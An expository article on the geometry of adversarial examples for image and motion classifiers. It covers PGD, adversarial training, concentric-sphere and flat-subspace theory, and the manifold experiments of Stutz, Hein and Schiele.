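# Do adversarial examples lie near the data manifold? Images, skeletal motion and data where the assumption fails

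## The data manifold and three claims about adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong, although its true label stays the same. For instance, adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a cat can make a classifier output "truck" while people still see a cat. Most research concerns images, but attacks also exist for text, software, sensor recordings and captured human movement. Much of the theory is geometric. Real data occupy only a thin region of the space of all possible inputs, called the data manifold, which raises the question of where adversarial examples lie relative to it.

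Some defences depend on whether adversarial examples lie near the data manifold. *Defending Black-box Skeleton-based Human Activity Classifiers* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2022) presents one such defence, BEAT (Bayesian Energy-based Adversarial Training), for classifiers that recognise human activities from the positions of a person's joints. The paper assumes that all adversarial examples lie close to the manifold and cites earlier work on images and skeletal motion in support, but adds that this assumption need not hold for other data.

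### Classifiers, attacks and defences

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of several classes. A neural network takes its input as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, is a list of 3,072. Each image is a point in a space of 784 or 3,072 dimensions, and a change to the image is a step δ from the clean input x to a new point x' = x + δ. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network assigns the correct class a low probability.

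Attackers want the step to be small, and its size can be measured with different norms. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change in any single number. The perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen norm. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 allows a change of up to 0.1 in every pixel at once, whereas an L2 budget limits the total change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) call an adversarial example regular when the budget is the only constraint.

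In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, and any defence around it. A black-box attacker knows less, and may only be able to send inputs and see the predicted class, or may build adversarial examples against their own network and hope that these also fool the target.

The usual white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one update many times:

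$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here L is the loss, θ the network's weights and y the correct label. The update moves each pixel by a small amount α in the direction, brighter or darker, that would raise the loss, as given by the sign of the gradient. The operator Π then returns the point to B, the set of inputs within the budget. Under the L-infinity norm, it does this by clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. The formula does not involve the data manifold.

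The same computation serves the defence. In adversarial training the developer runs the attack during training and fits the network to what comes out:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Against the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tested, their models trained this way reached more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

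Many other defences have looked better than they were. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described one common reason. Some defences leave the attack without a usable gradient, for example because they include a random or non-differentiable step, so PGD fails to find adversarial examples that still exist. Of nine defences from one 2018 conference, seven relied on such obfuscated gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh in part.

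The remedy is an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence under test, but such attacks are easy to do badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the later defences they examined, although nearly all had been published with an adaptive evaluation.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which is intended as a standard minimum test and needs no tuning. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, and the other two work differently. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under attack, was lower than published in all but two cases,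 and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

Such a figure is only an upper bound, because a stronger attack may lower it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that neural networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

This history also bears on the geometry. An attack finds a biased sample of the adversarial examples that exist, because its search rule favours certain kinds. Measurements of where PGD ends up therefore describe only the examples PGD finds, and a claim about *all* adversarial examples needs other support.

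### The manifold and the directions around it

An image whose 3,072 pixel values are chosen at random looks like television static. Recognisable photographs take up a tiny part of the space of possible images, but they can vary continuously within it. For example, a face can turn, or the light on it can change, and every image along the way is still a photograph of a face. The textbook-style *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) also uses faces to illustrate the manifold hypothesis, the idea that a few degrees of freedom describe most high-dimensional data sets. It notes that machine learning uses the word "manifold" loosely. In mathematics, a d-dimensional manifold is a set that looks flat and d-dimensional from close up, as the surface of the Earth looks like a plane to someone standing on it. Nobody has shown that photographs form such a set exactly.

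Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, model each class as a manifold of its own and take the data manifold to be all of them together. They draw attention to the codimension, which is the dimension of the whole space minus that of the manifold. For images it is enormous. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the CIFAR-10 photographs of a single class have about 10 dimensions by one method and about 20 by another, out of 3,072. (The "perceptual manifold" in their title argument is a different object, the set of all inputs that a *network* assigns to a class with high confidence. In a standard network it has around 3,060 dimensions.)

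At any point of a smooth d-dimensional manifold in a D-dimensional space, d independent directions are tangent to the manifold and the remaining D − d are perpendicular to it. With d = 20 and D = 3,072, a step in a random direction has on average less than 1% of its squared length along the manifold and the rest perpendicular to it.

Projecting an input onto the manifold means replacing it with the nearest point on the manifold, and the distance between the two is the input's distance from the manifold. Some inputs have no single nearest point. The centre of a circle, for example, is equally far from every point on the circle. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) restates a result from differential geometry that for any smooth, compact manifold there is some distance Δ, depending only on the manifold, within which every input has exactly one nearest point.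 Beyond Δ, the projection may be ambiguous. Real photographs pose a more basic problem because no one has the manifold itself. Researchers project onto a model of it, such as the set of images that a generative network can produce or a flat patch through neighbouring training examples, so the distances they report are distances to that model.

### Three claims

Researchers make three claims about where adversarial examples lie relative to the data manifold, often without distinguishing them. The claims are that adversarial examples leave the manifold, that some lie on it, and that all lie close to it.

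Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that adversarial examples leave the manifold because its codimension is high, meaning that many directions lead off it. A network can classify every point of a low-dimensional manifold correctly and still be wrong at many points just beside it, because the training data cover none of these directions. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists their paper among several that reached this conclusion, and names defences and attacks that exploit it. *GeoDetect* (2026), a method for detecting attacks on models that process images and text jointly, expresses the claim with two thresholds, α and γ. Clean embeddings (the network's internal vectors for its inputs) lie within a distance α of a manifold, and adversarial ones lie at least γ away from it, where γ is larger than α.

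The claim that some adversarial examples lie on the manifold needs more care about labels. Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example as one that the classifier gets wrong even though the original label is still the most probable one under the distribution of real data. Without that condition, an attacker could move along the manifold from a handwritten 5 to a real 6 and count the answer "6" as a mistake. An on-manifold adversarial example could occur in real data, so it is an ordinary classifier error that lies near an input the classifier gets right.

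Stutz and colleagues report that regular adversarial examples leave the manifold and that some other adversarial examples lie on it. Regular adversarial examples are the ones an attack finds when only a perturbation budget constrains it. The two claims would contradict each other only if the first were about all adversarial examples.

A two-dimensional example can illustrate all three claims. Let t be the horizontal coordinate and u the vertical one. The data lie on the horizontal axis between −1 and 1, so the manifold is a line segment in a plane. The true label is "positive" to the right of zero and "negative" otherwise, and a point off the axis takes the label of the nearest point on it. Suppose a trained classifier outputs "positive" whenever t − 10u exceeds 0.02. On the axis, u is zero, so the classifier errs only for t between 0 and 0.02, which is 1% of the segment. Suppose also that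 an attacker can move any point by an L2 distance of up to 0.1.

- From the clean point (0.5, 0), a step of 0.05 straight up gives t − 10u = 0. The answer flips to "negative", and the adversarial example has left the manifold. Nearly every clean point on the segment has one like it within the budget.
- From (0.08, 0), a step of 0.07 to the left arrives at (0.01, 0), inside the small stretch where the classifier errs. The true label is still "positive" and the point is still on the axis, so this adversarial example lies on the manifold. Among the points that the classifier gets right, only those with t up to 0.12 have one, about 5% of the segment.
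- No adversarial example of either kind is more than 0.1 from the axis, because the budget is 0.1.

The example is unusually simple because the smallest change that fools the classifier is almost exactly perpendicular to the data. Zhang and colleagues constructed a case where searching only along the manifold and perpendicular to it would miss the adversarial examples of nearly every data point. Their data again lie on a segment and share one label, and the classifier labels them all correctly. Its decision boundary is well out of the attacker's reach except at many narrow notches, where it dips to a height of ε/2 above the segment. The combined width of the notches shrinks towards zero as their number grows, so almost no data point has an adversarial example directly above it. But every data point has a notch close by to one side, and a slanted step of length ε reaches it, so the attacker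 can fool the classifier at every data point.

The manifold point nearest to an adversarial example therefore need not be the clean input it came from. That point and the clean input can be up to 2ε apart under a perturbation budget of ε.

### Why the third claim comes so easily

In the two-dimensional example the third claim took one line, and the argument is no longer in general. The distance from x' to the manifold M is the distance to the nearest point of M. If the clean input x lies on M, then x is itself one of the candidates, and the nearest candidate cannot be further away than x is:

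$$\mathrm{dist}(x', M) = \min_{m \in M}\|x' - m\| \;\le\; \|x' - x\| \;\le\; \epsilon$$

The proof uses no fact about the classifier, the attack or the kind of data, so it covers every adversarial example within the budget, including those that no attack has found. If the clean data lie within α of M rather than on it, the bound weakens to α + ε. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell define an adversarial example as a misclassified point within ε of a class manifold, so nearness is true by definition. They describe the set of all such points as a tube around the data.

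I would be odd, then, to treat "off the manifold" and "near the manifold" as rivals.

*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (September 2026) describes ordinary attacks that drift off the manifold while every point they visit stays within ε of the clean image.

The inequality probably explains why authors assume nearness without much argument. Wang and colleagues write in one place that adversarial examples are close to the clean data and in another that they are close to the data manifold, and the second claim follows from the first as long as the clean data lie on the manifold. The bound doesn't help if the attacker's perturbation has no size limit, or if the limit applies to something other than distance in the space where the manifold lies. It is also only an upper bound. It holds for an adversarial example that moved along the manifold, which is at distance zero, and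 for one that left at a right angle, which is at a distance equal to the whole perturbation (as long as it stays within Δ).

### How close is close

Changing each of D numbers by ε gives an L2 change of ε√D, so small changes to every pixel can add up to a large L2 change. Stutz and colleagues attack images of 28 by 28 pixels with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, which allows an L2 change of up to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Each image has 3,072 numbers, so the L2 change can reach 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74.

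The L2 distance between two images of pure random noise is typically the square root of D/6, or about 11.4 for the small greyscale images and 22.6 for the colour ones. The first budget therefore permits a step almost three quarters as long as the distance between two noise images, and the second a step of less than 8% of it. Noise is a crude yardstick for real pictures, but the difference between the two cases is clear. Both budgets are standard, and adversarial examples count as "close to the manifold" under the inequality with either one.

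The choice of norm matters as much as the size of the budget. An L2 budget of 8.4 would let an attacker turn 70 black pixels white, enough to redraw a letter, while the L-infinity budget of 0.3 limits the change to each pixel to 0.3. Stutz and colleagues set the budget at 1.5 when they repeat their attack under the L2 norm on images of the same size.

Robustness under one norm does not carry over to another either. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove this for two concentric spheres, where the best decision boundary under L-infinity gets closer to the data in L2 distance as the dimension grows. They also report that when Schott and colleagues tested a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L-infinity attacks, its accuracy fell to 35% under L2 attacks and to zero under attacks that limit only how many pixels change.

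The gap between classes is a better yardstick for the budget than noise is. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider the points that are equally far from two class manifolds and have no other class manifold closer. If the budget is smaller than the distance from the data to the closest of these points, there can be a classifier that is right everywhere in the tube. With a larger budget, the tubes of different classes overlap, and a point within the budget of a clean 5 may be nearer to the 6s. Projecting that point onto the manifold then gives the wrong digit, and it is no longer obvious that its true label is still 5.

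### Near does not mean probable

Distance treats all directions alike, and data do not. Suppose the data follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01 in some direction perpendicular to the manifold, which is a way of saying that the manifold has a little thickness. A step of 0.1 in that direction covers ten standard deviations. The density falls by a factor of

$$\exp\left(\frac{(0.1)^2}{2 \times (0.01)^2}\right) = e^{50} \approx 5 \times 10^{21}$$

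The same step in a direction where the data have a standard deviation of 1 lowers the density by half a per cent. Both points are 0.1 from where they started, but this one is an ordinary input, while the first would essentially never occur in real data. If the manifold has no thickness, any point off it has zero density, however near it is. Stutz and colleagues describe regular adversarial examples as points of this kind.

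Some evidence suggests that attacks go in the thin directions. *GeoDetect* found that, in a version of the image-and-text model CLIP, adversarial embeddings had a larger share of their energy than clean ones in the directions that clean data use least.

So a defence that needs adversarial examples to be *probable* needs more than the inequality. BEAT, for example, infers from their closeness to the manifold that they have low energy, which in its model means high density.

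### What to ask of each case

A report that adversarial examples lie near the manifold means little unless we know how it defines the manifold and whether it measures the distance to the manifold or only to the clean input. The next things to know are the perturbation budget, the norm and, if anyone has measured it, the gap between classes. By the inequality, the distance to the manifold can be at most the size of the perturbation. A distance well below that would be informative, because it would mean that the attack had moved mostly along the manifold.

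Being near the data manifold does not make an adversarial example probable as real data, and for a defence like BEAT its probability may matter more than its nearness. With database records, programs and text, there may be no small step between two valid inputs. If there is none, the inequality does not apply, and a claim that the examples lie near the manifold would need another basis.

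## Test cases where the manifold is known exactly

When researchers generate artificial data, they choose the manifold and can write down a formula for it, so they don't need to approximate it. In one well-known case, the data lie on two spheres, and an attack finds adversarial examples on the spheres themselves. In another, the data lie in a flat subspace, and training leaves the classifier vulnerable to perturbations perpendicular to that subspace.

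### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (often cited by its workshop title, *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to distinguish points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3. Each point is equally likely to come from either sphere and can be anywhere on its surface. The label depends only on the distance from the centre, so comparing that distance with 1.15 classifies every point correctly. In the main experiments the space has 500 dimensions, and each sphere is a 499-dimensional surface in it.

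The first classifier, a network with two hidden layers, was trained on 50 million points. Gilmer and colleagues then drew 10 million fresh points from each sphere, and the network classified all 20 million correctly. To look for errors that random sampling had missed, they changed PGD to rescale the point to its original distance from the centre after every step, which returns it to the sphere it started from. Any error found this way is an on-manifold adversarial example, and its true label cannot have changed.

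The attack did find errors on the inner sphere. The mean distance from a random point to the nearest error it found was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The best possible decision boundary lies midway between the spheres, 0.15 straight outwards from the inner one, so the on-manifold errors were hardly further away than that boundary. The true nearest errors may be even closer, since PGD does not always find them.

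The effect disappeared in low dimensions. In two dimensions, a network trained on 100 points made no errors on the manifold, and the attack found none in any tested space with fewer than 100 dimensions. At 100 dimensions, the mean distance levelled off at about 0.7 during training.

### Why rare errors can lie near almost every point

Gilmer and colleagues prove that this closeness follows from the error rate alone. Let E be the set of points on the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, p its accuracy there (at least one half, but below 1), and d(E) the mean distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest point of E. Then, in n dimensions,

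$$d(E) \le O\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The O allows for a constant factor, which is close to 1 in the paper's numerical checks. The bound holds regardless of the classifier's architecture or training.

The proof sketch has two steps. The first uses a geometric result from 1977 that, among all sets covering a given share of the sphere, a cap (the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut) is the furthest from a random point on average. The average distance to a cap is therefore an upper limit for error sets of the same size, whatever their shape. The second step finds where the cap begins. The squares of a random point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1/√n, and for large n it nearly follows a bell curve. A cap that covers a share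 1 − p of the sphere therefore begins at a distance of about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n from the equator.

In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045. At an error rate of 1%, the cap begins Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326 standard deviations from the equator, a distance of 0.104. Nearly all of the sphere lies within a few standard deviations of the equator, so the mean distance to the cap is about 0.10, and about 98% of the sphere is within 0.2 of it. On a unit sphere in three dimensions, the mean distance to a cap with 1% of the area is about 1.2. Errors are equally rare in both cases, but in 500 dimensions almost all the correct points lie close to the edge of the cap.

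The distance grows slowly as accuracy improves. Cutting the error rate from one in 100 points to one in 10 million only slightly more than doubles the bound, to 5.2/√500, or about 0.23. The measured distance of 0.18 is consistent with a network that made no errors in 20 million samples. For the mean distance to reach 0.3, the gap between the two spheres, the error rate would have to fall to about one in a hundred billion.

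Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, in three architectures and with training sets from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the mean distance to the nearest error was close to the largest the theorem allows. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters behaved much like one with a single hidden layer. The errors were not unusually close to the data for their rate, so making the networks much more robust on this data set requires reducing the error rate.

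The single-layer network also shows how such rare errors arise. It squares its hidden values, and its decision boundary is an ellipsoid:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$$

where z is a rotated copy of the input. It classifies both spheres perfectly if every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. After training on one million points it made no errors on 20 million test points, yet most of its coefficients were outside that range (325 of the 500 according to the text, 394 according to a figure caption). For a random point, coefficients that are too large and too small cancel in the sum. An attacker moves the point towards an axis with a wrong coefficient, where the cancellation fails.

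Such errors are avoidable, because the same network learned a perfect boundary when trained on an unlimited stream of fresh points. But when training started from a perfect boundary and used a limited training set, errors returned within 1,000 steps, and the worst-case loss rose even though the average loss kept falling.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust solution. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84. Linking all points closer than a threshold just above 1.41 therefore connects the inner points and leaves the outer ones isolated. A small change to a test point doesn't alter this pattern.

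### From spheres to images

Gilmer and colleagues found that the sphere theorem could not hold in the same form for the MNIST handwritten digits. They constructed a region of image space that contains 1% of the digits, yet the digits lie at a mean L2 distance of 6.59 from it. Unlike a sphere, which has the same spread in every direction, the digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so an error region can lie at the far end of a direction with large variation.

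Real networks also depart from the pattern. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had a mean distance to the nearest error of 1.3. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had twice the error rate, 1.4%, but a larger mean distance, estimated at 5.0. The true distance may be smaller, but the comparison suggests that networks can become more robust on digits without first becoming more accurate.

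The argument also works only if the manifold itself has many dimensions. Each sphere has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, so only one direction leads off it, while the manifold for a class of CIFAR-10 photographs has perhaps 20 dimensions. For a 20-dimensional sphere and an error rate of 1%, the formula gives a distance of about half the radius, which is not a small perturbation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, likewise concludes that the sphere bound alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

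Later authors have cited the sphere paper for opposite views. Diao, Shao and colleagues (2021), who introduce *BASAR*, an attack on classifiers of skeletal motion, cite it for the "common belief that adversarial samples only exist off-manifold". Stutz and colleagues cite it both for the assumption that adversarial examples leave the manifold and for finding some on it in a toy data set. In the sphere paper, Gilmer and colleagues attribute the off-manifold view to other researchers, say that they designed their attack to test it, and report errors on the manifold. *BASAR* also finds on-manifold examples, so its results agree with those of the sphere paper.

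However, the manifold attack stays on the sphere because its projection step forces it to, so the experiment does not show that an ordinary attack would stay there.

### Data in a flat subspace

A flat subspace can leave the attacker thousands of directions off the manifold. Suppose that all inputs lie in a flat subspace P through the origin, and that a linear classifier outputs the sign of w·x, where w is its vector of weights. With labels y of 1 or −1, loss ℓ and step size η, one step of gradient descent is

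$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_i \ell'(y_i\, w_t \cdot x_i)\, y_i\, x_i$$

Each term of the sum is a number multiplied by a training input. The inputs all lie in P, so the whole sum lies in P, and the update has no component perpendicular to it. If w⊥ is the perpendicular part of the weights, then

$$w^{\perp}_{t+1} = w^{\perp}_t = \dots = w^{\perp}_0$$

The perpendicular weights keep their initial values, which are usually random, however long training lasts. They don't affect accuracy because w⊥·x is zero for every x in P, so no test on real data would reveal them.

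Suppose the data vary along one direction, in which the trained weight is 1, and there are 10,000 perpendicular directions with a leftover weight of 0.1 each. An input at position 1 gets an output of 1. An attacker who stays on the manifold has to move the input by 1 to bring the output down to zero. The perpendicular weights form a vector of length 0.1 × √10,000 = 10, so a step in the opposite direction to this vector lowers the output by ten times the step's length. A step of 0.1, which changes each of the 10,000 perpendicular coordinates by only 0.001, reaches the decision boundary, and any longer step flips the label.

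The effect of a perpendicular step depends heavily on its direction. A step of 0.1 in a random perpendicular direction typically changes the output by about 0.01, so random noise of that size is harmless. The shortest adversarial step is just under 0.1 long and has about 1% of its squared length along the manifold.

The example also depends on the initial weights being fairly large. A common scheme draws them with a standard deviation of one over the square root of the number of inputs, or about 0.01 here. The perpendicular weights would then have a total length of 1, and leaving the manifold would be no easier than moving along it.

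### Two-layer networks

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) extends the argument to a simple neural network. Each of its m hidden neurons computes a weighted sum of the d inputs and passes it on if it is positive (the ReLU function), and a second layer adds up the results. Ordinary gradient descent trains only the first layer, while the second stays fixed. The gradient for each neuron is again a multiple of an input, so the part of its weights perpendicular to the data subspace never changes.

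Let ℓ now be the number of perpendicular dimensions and k the number of neurons that are active for an input x in P. Under the common initialisation scheme, Melamed and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) the perpendicular part of the network's gradient satisfies

$$\left\|\Pi_{P^\perp}\frac{\partial N(x)}{\partial x}\right\| \ge \sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

N is the network's output, and Π projects onto the directions perpendicular to P. If half the neurons are active and nearly all directions are perpendicular to P, the bound is about 0.5.

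A large gradient does not guarantee an adversarial example, because neurons switch on and off along the way. A second theorem supplies one. It gives a single perpendicular direction that flips the label of any input in P, with a step no longer than

$$8\sqrt{2}\; N(x)\,\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}}$$

where N(x) stands for the size of the output and k′ counts the active neurons whose second-layer weight pulls towards the other label. The direction is the same for every input, and only the length of the step differs. For the training points with the smallest outputs, N(x) grows only very slowly with d, because training effectively stops once the outputs are large enough. An input with coordinates of around 1 has length √d, so the step becomes tiny by comparison as d increases.

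At the size of real images, this second theorem covers very little. It requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which allows at most eight hidden neurons for 3,072 inputs. If k′ is a quarter of m, the permitted step is about 45 times the output, while the input is only about 55 long. Melamed and colleagues call the condition on ℓ a limitation of their proof technique, and their experiments cover cases that the proof does not. They trained a three-layer network on digits projected onto 32 dimensions. When the first layer started from smaller weights, perpendicular and unrestricted attacks needed longer steps, but there was almost no effect on attacks within the data subspace.

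Smaller initial weights are one of two remedies they analyse. The other is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. With decay strength λ, T steps multiply the perpendicular weights by (1 − ηλ)^T. In the linear example, with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, they fall to 37% of their initial size after 100,000 steps. If the on-manifold weight remains 1, the perturbation that flips the label grows from 0.1 to 0.27. After a million steps, the perpendicular weights are close to zero.

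Recent results on these remedies are mixed. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) derives robustness bounds for deeper networks that depend on both the size of the initial weights and the number of training epochs. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) reports that stronger weight decay removes the off-subspace error faster but increases the error on the task itself. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) suggests that weight decay may even do harm. In image classifiers, stronger weight decay reduced the effective dimension of the internal representations, which makes features interfere with one another, and attacks can exploit that interference.

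### When the data are not exactly flat

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) object in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that leftover weights cannot be the main cause of adversarial examples. Under the usual losses, the on-manifold weights keep growing during training, so the fixed perpendicular weights matter less and less. If the on-manifold weight in the linear example grew from 1 to 100, a perpendicular attack would need a step of 10, while an on-manifold attack would still need a step of only 1.

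That is correct in the limit, but training approaches the limit very slowly. With the logistic loss, the weight grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, so reaching 100 would take something like e¹⁰⁰ steps. Haldar and colleagues accept that initialisation still matters when training is finite.

Their own model drops exact flatness. The data form k clusters, each with d dimensions of its own in a space of D dimensions, and each cluster has a small random shift in all D directions. The shifts help to identify the cluster and hence its label, so training now *learns* weights in directions that are perpendicular to the variation within clusters. No leftover initial weights are necessary. For a two-layer ReLU network trained to convergence, Haldar and colleagues prove that an off-manifold adversarial perturbation exists with

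$$\|z_\perp\|_2 = O\!\left(\frac{d}{c\sqrt{k g \tau^2}}\right), \qquad \|z_\perp\|_\infty = O\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{2\log(2g)}}{c\,g\,\tau}\right)$$

Here g = D − d is the dimension gap (the paper's term for codimension), τ is the typical size of a shift in each coordinate, and c is the share of clusters that belong to the smaller class. As the gap widens, the L-infinity bound goes to zero. The L2 bound only levels off, because the assumptions force τ to shrink as D grows, and the bound for on-manifold perturbations is comparable or slightly lower. The theory therefore does not show that leaving the manifold takes a smaller L2 perturbation than staying on it. The L-infinity result largely reflects the factor of √D between the two norms.

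In simulations with 100 intrinsic dimensions, the on-manifold part of unrestricted attacks shrank as D grew. Small initial weights and weight decay helped only slightly, as expected if the model had learned the harmful weights during training.

Haldar and colleagues also widened the gap between the number of pixels and the intrinsic dimension for real images. Adding a grey border three pixels wide to MNIST digits increases the number of pixels from 784 to 1,156 without changing the distance between any two images. Networks trained on images with wider borders could be fooled by smaller L2 perturbations, until the effect levelled off. Because the border pixels never vary, weights left over from initialization could also have contributed. In another test, higher-resolution photographs of dogs and churches were easier to attack, although their estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changed. But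 the attacks had a fixed L-infinity limit, which allows an L2 perturbation five times as large at 320 pixels a side as at 64.

In a follow-up, *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) treat the off-manifold directions as ones in which the data vary very little. Gradient descent learns slowly in these directions. In a linear model, a direction with a hundredth of another's standard deviation takes roughly 10,000 times as long to learn, and a direction with no variation is never learned. They argue that this slow learning causes vulnerability when the classes cannot be separated along the manifold alone. Much longer training, or optimisers that correct for the difference in scale, made their classifiers considerably more robust.

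None of these theorems covers a general curved manifold, which Melamed and colleagues leave as an open problem. Stutz and colleagues offer a partial argument. If the loss is constant on the manifold around an input, its gradient at that input must be perpendicular to the manifold. This gives the initial direction of a gradient attack, but not how far the attack must move the input.

The dimension gap also cannot explain adversarial examples that lie on the manifold, an objection Salvatore and colleagues raise against explanations of this kind. The spheres are an extreme case, with a gap of only one dimension. However, in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of inputs grows, across several data sets of real images and several architectures.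 They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

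## Letters, clothing and faces in the experiments of Stutz, Hein and Schiele

Spheres and flat subspaces have exact formulas but look nothing like the images that classifiers usually handle, while real photographs have no formula. To get images whose manifold they knew exactly, Stutz and colleagues wrote a program that draws letters from a few parameters. They then repeated their experiments on handwriting, clothing and faces, where they had to estimate the manifold.

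In a 2019 paper at the computer-vision conference CVPR, Stutz, Hein and Schiele claimed that regular adversarial examples leave the manifold and that others lie on it. They also made two claims about training, that robustness against on-manifold examples amounts to generalization (accuracy on new data from the same source) and that robustness against regular ones is largely independent of generalization.

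### The images and the attack

The artificial set, FONTS, contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. For each letter and typeface, a program makes 112 versions with a random shift, shear, size and rotation (up to 90 degrees either way), giving 1.12 million greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Six numbers determine the transformation, so each combination of letter and typeface has its own six-dimensional sheet in the 784-dimensional space of images. The manifold consists of all 10,000 sheets. The program is differentiable, so an attacker can follow gradients through it from the image back to the six numbers.

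The other three datasets contain real images. EMNIST contains handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing in ten classes, both in the same size and format as FONTS. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, which Stutz and colleagues shrank to 56 by 48 pixels and classified as male or female.

The classifiers were small convolutional networks trained on sets of different sizes, which controlled how well they generalized. For FONTS, the code that Stutz and colleagues published lists thirteen sizes, from 250 to 40,000 images, with five networks for each. The main attack was PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. It ran for at most 40 steps and stopped as soon as the predicted label changed. As a result, many perturbations were smaller than the budget.

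### How far regular adversarial examples are from the manifold

On FONTS, Stutz and colleagues looked for the point on the manifold nearest to an adversarial example x' by searching the generator's parameters z:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|x' - \mathrm{dec}(z)\|_2^2$$

Here dec is the decoder, the function that turns parameters into an image. The search varied only the six transformation parameters and kept the letter and typeface of the original image. It ran for 100 gradient steps, and further steps did not improve the result.

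EMNIST has no known generator, so they built a flat patch around each image instead. They took the 50 training images nearest to the adversarial example and subtracted the original image x from each. These differences form the columns of a matrix X and span a subspace of at most 50 dimensions. Least squares then finds the part of the perturbation δ that lies in the patch:

$$\beta^* = \arg\min_\beta \|X\beta - \delta\|_2^2$$

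The length of the remainder, δ − Xβ*, counts as the distance to the manifold.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele measured 4,377 regular adversarial examples on FONTS and 3,837 on EMNIST. On FONTS, the search nearly always ended at the original image or very close to it. The distance to the manifold was therefore about as large as the perturbation, as it would be if the perturbation were perpendicular to the manifold. The EMNIST results followed the same pattern.

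A right angle is not very surprising, because a random step would also leave the manifold almost perpendicularly. On FONTS, where the manifold has six dimensions, on average 6/784 of the random step's squared length, or 0.8%, would lie along the manifold. If the manifold is roughly flat nearby, the step's endpoint is 99.6% of the step's length away from it. For a 50-dimensional manifold, the figure is 97%.

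The distance is also an insensitive measure of direction. If a tenth of a perturbation's squared length lay along the manifold, about 13 times as much as for a random step, the distance to the manifold would still be 95% of the perturbation's length. The measurements rule out attacks that move mainly along the manifold, but not attacks that move along it much more than a random step would.

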